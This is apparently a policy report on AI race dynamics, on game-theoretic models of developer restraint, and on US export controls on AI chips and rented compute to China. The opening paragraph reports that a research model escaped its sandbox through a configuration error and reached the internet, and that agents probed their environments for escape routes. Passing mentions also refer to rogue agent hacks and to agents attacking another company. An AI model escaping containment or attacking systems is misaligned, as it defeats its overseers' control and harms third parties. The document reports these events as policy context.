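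In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said it had contained the incident and used the pause to strengthen its defenses. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before training resumed.

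No authority ordered these steps, so they refute the strongest form of the premise, that a developer in a race can never slow down on its own. They are weaker evidence against a more moderate form, because the training pauses lasted weeks and some work continued throughout. OpenAI's agents had also just attacked another company, so carrying on as before could itself have harmed OpenAI. OpenAI was also not the only developer to slow down. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, despite having dropped its pledge.

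*Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes similar behavior in a formal model. When the risk is high enough, the leading firm gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never slows, because the danger it avoids outweighs the lead it gives up. This would fit short pauses after a frightening incident, but it gives less reason to expect a pause of many months, or any pause over a danger that has shown no warning signs.

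### Promises, detection and trust

A promise is easier to keep if the other side can see a breach and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two profit-seeking firms would hold each other to a safe pace without government. Each firm can change its speed of development at any time, up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g below that maximum. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

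The result depends on the "effective hazard", a number that summarizes how dangerous it is to race from the safety boundary. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. If α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, two firms that start level at the boundary cannot sustain a safe pace. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable, much like the two-player example when a lone racer gets only 2. Above 1, pacing is stable and unrestrained racing is not.

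In the middle range, the threat that a rival will race forever after any breach can be enough to keep both firms at a safe pace. This is a serious objection to the claim that only law can remove the fear of losing ground. But the threat depends on detecting a breach, and a developer's best models may exist inside the company long before anyone outside sees them. When Fudenberg and Koh's model hides each firm's progress until deployment, a longer delay lets a cheat build a larger lead before its rival responds. In much of the middle range, both firms then keep to a safe pace only if the delay stays below a certain length. A law that forced companies to disclose what they were training could therefore help even if it set no limit on training.

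*Racing to Ruin* adds each firm's suspicion that its rival may be a type that never stops. Firms in this model cannot restart once they stop. When they have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms will probably stop. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help, because it can tempt a firm to wait for that proof before stopping itself.

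Armstrong and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the case for transparency. In the example above with two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. But those teams choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other later, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models can. The type of information also matters. An inspector could assure a company's rivals that it had kept to a limit without revealing how capable its models were or how close the race was.

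Even with perfect information, companies' interests would differ from the public's. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so a risk could be too small to make them slow down but still far too large for everyone else. The argument for a binding rule is strongest in that case, because promises between companies offer little protection when neither wants to slow down.

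### Whether governments can make such a rule

A rule has to bind even the least cautious developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about Anthropic's revised policy, a commenter quotes a warning that even regulation could be "too hard to enforce across the board", so that responsible developers comply while irresponsible ones rush forward. The number of programs exaggerates the problem, though, because few of them could afford to train a frontier model. A rule tied to large amounts of computing power could exempt the rest for as long as frontier training remains expensive.

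A rule that covers the right companies can still be too lax. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models regulation as a minimum level of safety investment for a general-purpose developer and a specialist. It warns that weak regulation can backfire, so passing a rule is not necessarily better than passing none.

It is also hard to say what a strict rule should require. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It suggests in its policy that third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are adequate. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, this makes up for low precision with high delegation. It would work only if the third parties had the expertise and independence to reject a weak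 argument from a company that knew its model better than they did.

Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Large companies can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over more revenue, and a cap on the pace of development could preserve their lead. A high threshold would spare small developers the paperwork, but the leading companies could still shape the rule to suit themselves.

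Others fear that an agency able to halt any frontier model could use that power to punish a company the government dislikes, or to keep the strongest systems for its own use. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and four months later forced the company to suspend its most advanced models. To limit this danger, Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and would bar any other department or official from suspending its development, release or internal use. These limits make abuse harder, but they also slow the response to an emergency, and the fear of delay will probably grow as models become more capable.

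### China and the value of a lead

The most common political objection is that binding rules would give China the lead. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the two-player example, an American law would bind A but not B.

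How much this matters depends partly on how long the rule delays developers. A duty that delayed each new model by two weeks would use up little of a six-month lead, while an indefinite halt would use up all of it. It also depends on how Chinese leaders see the risk. Visible American restraint might make restraint more attractive to them if they believe that racing alone would endanger them too, but not if they believe they could win safely. Lawmakers could hedge by making the stricter duties conditional on similar rules abroad. Anthropic has taken a similar approach as a company, with commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

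Supporters of rival-restraint propose another answer, slowing China down so that the United States can be careful without falling behind. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone knows each other's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to full safety. A leader that is 0.3 ahead with an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6. With a wider lead and nothing else changed, it would choose to be safer.

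Critics reply that denying technology to a rival can also provoke it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If chip controls widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. The behavioral experiment supports this concern, since fear of falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. NDTV reports that after the latest US chip curbs in November, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero spoke of a "spiral of additional export controls". However, a threat of trade retaliation does not show that Chinese developers have sped up their work or cut their precautions.

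A lead also helps only if the leader uses it to be more cautious. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the most capable model creates risk, so a follower can race without adding to the danger until it catches up. But if safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing instead of using its advantage to pause. A government that restrains its rival but not its own developers may just get a faster leader. The argument for gaining a lead therefore requires binding limits on domestic developers as well as controls that slow the rival.

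## Export controls on AI chips

The main American measure for slowing China's AI developers is the export license requirement for advanced AI chips, which BIS introduced in October 2022. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. The requirement easily counts as enforceable text under the six questions, but BIS has changed which chips need a license and how readily it grants them almost every year since 2022.

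### How a chip comes under control

A distributor that wants to send Nvidia H100s from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, to a data center in Shanghai must first determine whether American law applies. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods in the United States, American-made goods anywhere and, through "foreign direct product" rules, some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) explains that the foreign direct product rules apply only to particular combinations of items, destinations, buyers and uses. Advanced AI chips bound for China are one such combination. Because advanced chip factories depend on American tools, the H100 falls under the regulations even if it never passes through the United States.

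The distributor then classifies the product. Chips above a performance threshold fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090, so selling a finished server instead of loose chips does not avoid the control.

Exporters need a license to send these chips to about 45 countries, including five that BIS added in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also need one for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Buyers on the Entity List face separate restrictions.

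End-use controls can apply even to a chip too weak to be covered by 3A090, for example if it is going into a Chinese supercomputer or a weapons program. An exporter can't avoid liability by asking no questions, because the regulations treat awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable as knowledge of it. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that an exporter has to resolve before it ships. The agency added five in October 2023 and eight more in December 2024.

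The Shanghai shipment needs a license, so the distributor applies to BIS. According to Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China*, the Commerce Department then sends the application to the State, Energy and Defense departments, which have 30 days to respond, and the president makes the final decision.

Officials decide license applications under a review standard, which sets their starting position. Under a presumption of approval, which covers most chip exports to the United Arab Emirates, they grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant overcomes that presumption. Case-by-case review has no default.

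In January 2026, BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China. Exporting these chips to China without a license is still illegal, but companies that used to expect a refusal now have a reason to apply, and BIS estimated that it would receive about 100 more applications a year. The change replaced a near-total ban with shipment-by-shipment control and gave officials wide discretion, since they can approve nearly every application or hardly any without changing the regulations.

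### How BIS measures a chip

The main measure in 3A090 is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so their published speeds already include the factor of 2. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip works with.

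Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives nearly the same TPP. The regulations use the highest value at any bit length, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a different bit length. They exclude the higher speeds advertised for sparse calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

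A chip falls into 3A090.a, the stricter part of the classification, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The H100 measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.

The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the license requirement by splitting a chip into smaller ones. For example, a manufacturer could replace one 800-square-millimeter chip that has a TPP of 16,000 with four 200-square-millimeter chips that each have a TPP of 4,000. All four would fall below the 4,800 threshold, but their density would still be 20, so they would still need a license. A second tier, 3A090.b, covers weaker data-center chips, including those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6.

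Manufacturers have repeatedly designed chips to fall just below the control thresholds. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had high processing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of the A100 and H100 but had slower links. After BIS dropped the link-speed test in 2023, Nvidia cut the processing power instead and sold the H20.

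| Nvidia chip | TPP | What decided its status | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | Link speed of 600 GB/s | Needs a license since 2022 |
| A800 | about 5,000 | Link speed of 400 GB/s | Free of the control until late 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | Link speed of 400 GB/s | Free of the control until late 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | TPP just under 2,400, density about 2.9 | Free of the control until April 2025 |
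| H200 | about 15,800 | TPP under 21,000, memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | TPP over 21,000 | Presumption of denial |

TPP also doesn't measure how fast a chip can read a model's weights from memory, which often matters more than raw calculation speed when running a finished model. The H20 had faster memory than the H100 but less than a sixth of its TPP, so it was good for serving users but poor for training.

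### The rules from 2022 to January 2025

The October 2022 rule created export classifications 3A090 and 4A090 and also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the thresholds, added more destinations and extended the license requirement to companies from restricted countries that operate abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) described these changes as closing loopholes in the first rule. When some companies asked for more warning of new controls, the bureau replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts.

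In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor, and on more chipmaking equipment. It wanted to stop China from building a self-sufficient chip industry as well as from buying foreign chips.

Chips that TSMC had made for another customer turned up in AI processors from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in January 2025. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* sets out checks for chip factories and the firms that package and test chips. These firms must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under export-control category 3A090.a. They can overcome the presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the chip's designer. In the same month, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion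 Rule, which BIS never enforced.

### The H20 and H200 reversals

The Trump administration first tightened the controls, blocking sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then persuaded Trump to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). In late August, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said that Washington had not published a regulation codifying the payment. Unlike the license requirement, the payment had only been announced and was not law.

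In December 2025, Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, with a 25% fee for the government. The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. The administration's case was partly commercial. Kessler, the head of BIS, said controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Other officials argued that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia chips would buy fewer from Huawei, leaving it with less money and less reason to catch up. Chris McGuire, a national security official under President Biden, called the chips "the one thing holding China back in AI", according to Asia Financial.

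The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions for case-by-case review of chip exports to China. Chips qualify if they have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just qualifies. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.

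The cap on a product's sales to China is half of its US sales. Both totals are in aggregate total processing performance (TPP) and run from the day the product first shipped to American customers, so the cap is looser than an annual quota would be. If a company had sold 2 million units of a chip in the US since launch, it could send up to 1 million to China, even if American customers had since switched to a better chip.

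The chips also must not go to military users, and the exporter must list any customers in China or seven other countries who will rent time on them. A buyer that rents out the chips must agree not to pass the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS permits it.

An independent American laboratory must test samples from every chip shipment before it leaves the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that shipments from third countries stay under a presumption of denial. Chips from Taiwan must therefore enter the United States first, where they face a 25% tariff, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports. The tariff raises the money Trump wanted without an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids.

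Oddly, the rule gives a Chinese company case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but keeps a presumption of denial for its data center in Malaysia. The rule's conditions are much easier to check before export than afterwards. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but to learn who is using it a year later, BIS depends largely on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter.

### How many H200s reached China

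In December 2025, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). But in July 2026, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

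By November, the US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and the Chinese government had become the main obstacle. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the H200's generation, to China. The company had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Nvidia did not say how much of this came from the H200 or why it had stopped the shipments, but it was under political pressure.

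These figures are hard to reconcile. Kessler's statement covered Hong Kong, so nearly all of the 600,000 chips must have arrived after mid-July. But $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is only $4,000 per chip, far less than an H200 costs. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in another period or under another country, or the stockpile may be smaller than CNA's two anonymous sources said. Chinese companies probably had tens of thousands of licensed H200s that they could use on the mainland.

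Nvidia's decision to stop was voluntary. The January rule remained in force, and the company could apply for new licenses whenever it liked.

### Smuggling, prosecutions and the capacity to enforce

Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders and academic papers and found that elite universities, data-center firms and entities with military ties had sought Nvidia H200 chips through unofficial channels while exports were still illegal, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025). These documents are good evidence of who wanted the chips but little evidence of how many arrived.

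CNA's sources put the unofficial price in China of a server with eight H200s at more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remain under a presumption of denial, cost more than 20 million yuan. The existence of a market price shows that smugglers can deliver servers, but the high prices suggest that they cannot deliver enough. China's own import limits also push prices up.

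Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The later *No Red Flags* estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is far higher, equivalent to between one and two million chips if all were H100s, depending on whether the figure includes power for servers and cooling. The two estimates cover different periods, but the gap also reflects how little of the trade outsiders can observe.

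A newer method looks for traces of the chips in the models themselves. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, which suggest that developers trained them on Blackwell chips. This method is useful because it doesn't depend on informants or shipping records. But the patterns alone would not show whether the chips were smuggled into China or whether Chinese developers rented them in foreign data centers, which was often legal before November 2026.

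Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026, the department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At $30,000 per chip, the Texas case involved only about 5,000 chips. A few convictions of that size each year would barely reduce smuggling if the trade is as large as the higher estimates, unless they deterred many other smugglers.

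BIS has few people to find such cases. In 2025, it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, a region smugglers use heavily. In July 2026, the agency sought a budget increase that would more than double its enforcement funding, but hiring trained investigators takes time. The H200 policy adds to the agency's work because BIS has promised to "routinely confirm" what exporters certify.

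One response to chip smuggling is to pay informants. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines resulting from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill's sponsor cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. An employee of one of these networks could earn millions by reporting it, which may be a cheaper way to detect smuggling than inspecting hundreds of data centers. The bill still needed House approval.

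### The effect on China's computing power

The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers. In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. When BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reports. Chinese executives have some reason to exaggerate shortages, because complaining may help them win subsidies or looser import rules at home. But investors tend to punish a company that admits it is short of chips, which makes such statements more credible.

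Chinese chipmakers have not filled the gap. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though output has probably grown since. In December 2025, Business Day's sources described Chinese chips as better suited to running models than to training them, and an executive at a Chinese cloud company said leading Chinese models still depended on Nvidia for training.

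China also gets AI computing power by renting capacity abroad and smuggling in chips, both of which avoid the license requirement for chips sent to China. If the Institute for Progress estimates for both are right, they supply more than two fifths of the country's total.

A threshold for each chip does not limit how many weaker chips a company can legally buy. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Many weak chips are a poor substitute for fewer strong ones in training, because the chips must constantly exchange data. But they can work well for answering users' requests, which the company can split among separate machines.

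US export controls caused only part of China's compute shortage in 2026. While 600,000 H200 chips sat in Hong Kong, the immediate obstacle was Beijing's refusal to let them into the mainland.

### The effect on Chinese models

A shortage of computing power does not translate directly into weaker models. The largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the research group Epoch AI, cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which the US company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 25 times as many. As of October 20, 2026, no released Chinese model had passed 10²⁶ by Epoch's estimates.

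The number of chips a company has limits its training runs. An H200 running at 40% of its theoretical speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day on 16-bit numbers. A company with 10,000 of them could match the largest Chinese run in about two months, but would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁶ operations. With all 600,000 chips from Hong Kong in one cluster, it could in theory reach that total in five days, but such a cluster would be hard to build or power.

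The gap in capability looks far smaller than the gap in computing power. The estimates given earlier put Chinese developers between six months and a year behind. One reason is that developers with few chips have worked hard to use them efficiently. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on only 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to get around the first thresholds. Many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of a large model is active for each task. Followers can also learn from published research and the outputs of American models, so they don't have to repeat every expensive experiment.

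The short lag, which critics take as proof that the controls failed, would also be expected if the controls worked on the chips they reached while smuggling and foreign data centers supplied much of the rest. If the evidence of training on Blackwell chips is right, some of the best Chinese models were built with restricted hardware, so they don't show what developers can do without it.

Supporters who credit the controls with the American lead face a similar problem, because US companies also have more money and a head start. To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been free to buy chips since 2022, and nobody has a convincing way to estimate that.

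Export controls probably limit some activities more than others. A determined Chinese developer can gather enough chips for one large training run, especially if the government helps concentrate them. It is harder to gather enough to also run hundreds of smaller experiments and serve millions of customers at the same time. The controls are therefore more likely to reduce the number of competitive Chinese developers, and how widely they can offer their models, than to keep the best one far behind. A single developer close behind may be enough to keep an American company racing, which would weaken the argument that the controls buy time for safety.

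### The Chip Security Act and its companions

Congress was close to tightening the controls in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill. The chip bills' prospects were good because the defense bill has passed every year for more than half a century. But neither chamber had voted on the final version, so the chip bills were not yet binding.

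The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or monitor inventories. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its response to a message. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal's round trip was at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away and cannot be in Shanghai. The chip needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or a smuggler could leave a decoy in Singapore to respond in its place. This method cannot locate a chip that stays offline, although the failure to respond could prompt an inspection.

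Nvidia and other companies had warned that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. In the week of the December agreement, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign customers that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This weakens the feasibility objection, but it doesn't show that tracking would work against a buyer trying to defeat it. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese developer could use a processor remotely while it stays in its declared data center in Malaysia.

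**The AI Overwatch Act** would limit how far the government could relax the controls. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported a committee vote of 42 to 2 in January for a version with two thresholds. Chips above the lower one would need a license, and chips above the higher one could not go to countries of concern. Congress could also block a license by joint resolution. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post saying it would handicap Trump's ability to position the US against China. The December version would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips for at least 18 months. During that time, officials could not allow such sales by changing a review standard, as BIS did for the H200.

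The third bill, the Match Act, would extend American restrictions on chipmaking equipment to allied suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML. US officials would first negotiate with the allies and impose controls on foreign companies only afterwards. The allies could lose a lot of business, since ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had contributed provisions on overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act but had not endorsed the bills. The bills had bipartisan support, and Hakeem Jeffries, who was expected to become Speaker of the House in January, had promised to work for them. If they failed in December, the next Congress would probably take them up again.

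### China's replies

China's strongest leverage is over raw materials. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its new controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optics and munitions. It later suspended the ban until late November 2026 as part of the trade truce, according to NDTV. These measures have probably done more than any argument about AI policy to make Washington cautious, as when it suspended the Affiliates Rule.

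China has also limited its own purchases. In 2025, it barred government-funded data centers and technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, Business Day reports, and Chinese officials cited security risks in the H20. In July 2026, officials told companies that they could receive limited quantities of the H200 for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, while relying on Chinese processors to run their models. This policy gives Huawei and other domestic chipmakers a protected market and leaves Chinese developers less exposed to future changes in US export policy.

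On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on its own AI technology. The draft from the Commerce and Science ministries would add 40 technologies to China's export-control catalog, 23 of them in AI. Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents for settings such as national defense.

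Other advanced models would need an export license. ChinaTalk lists three thresholds, any one of which would be enough to require it: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters (weights), or a global top-ten ranking on measures such as performance, usage or safety. No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, but four had passed the second. The third is vague because the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count. The controls would cover weights, source code and training methods, and the draft also lists chip designs and computing clusters.

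The ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But ChinaTalk argues that Beijing has mostly used the catalog to turn China's strengths into leverage, and the AI additions fit that pattern. The treatment of open models also suggests that safety is not the only aim. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises other open-source exports streamlined procedures, such as automatic licenses. A government worried mainly about misuse would have more reason to restrict published weights, because anyone can download and modify them.

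The license requirements were a draft, open for comment for a month, but a registration rule in the same announcement took effect immediately. Chinese companies must now register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including deals already under way. The rule also applies when a foreign owner takes control of the technology, so a Chinese AI company can't avoid it by moving to Singapore before selling itself to an American buyer. The agent developer Manus had moved to Singapore before it agreed to a sale to Meta. Chinese authorities later forced the companies to reverse the sale.

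## Controls on access to computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips could usually rent them in a data center abroad. This had been possible since 2009, according to the Japanese website Timewell. In advice that WilmerHale quotes, BIS wrote that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations) because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

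This advice left a large gap in the chip controls, because a customer can train a model on chips rented abroad and bring home the weights without importing the chips.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several large chip rentals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. These deals were legal, and would have been legal even if the data centers had been in the United States.

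Tan considers INF Tech's cluster far too small to train a new frontier model. It is too small for training runs the size of the largest American ones, but if its chips were B200s, it had about two and a half times the total processing performance (TPP) of the cluster on which DeepSeek reported training V3. Tencent's 15,000 chips have far more computing power. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they could match the computation used in the largest known Chinese training run in about 17 days.

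The Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign capacity makes up about 24% of China's AI computing power and expects the share to reach a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. These figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates of the country's total as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, partly because so little is known about remote access. Cloud providers could probably supply the missing numbers, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that they do not publish them.

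### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities, as companies in some other industries already do. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains that the proposal would also have let the government restrict access by malicious users. The proposal drew on an executive order about cyberattacks, according to the law firm Benesch, so it could cover data centers inside the United States, where export law has little reach. As a proposed rule, it imposed no duties.

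Customer checks are attractive because rented chips are in some ways easier to control than sold ones. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud providers already measure each customer's use in order to bill for it. A provider can also cut off a customer at once, while an exporter cannot recall a chip it has sold.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and divided countries into three tiers. The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, which could receive chips under a license exception. The third consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold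 New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that all other countries were in the second tier.

Each second-tier country could import chips with a combined 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that a country could as much as double its cap by adopting similar controls. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer each year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no license. American cloud companies could build beyond the caps if BIS approved them. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reports that they would have had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries. They could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group.

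The caps would have limited rental mainly by limiting the number of chips available to rent in countries such as Malaysia. They would not have stopped Tencent's deal in Japan, a first-tier country, although the rule's controls on model weights could have affected such arrangements. The chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), objected that the rule imposed country quotas on mainstream computing products regardless of their use.

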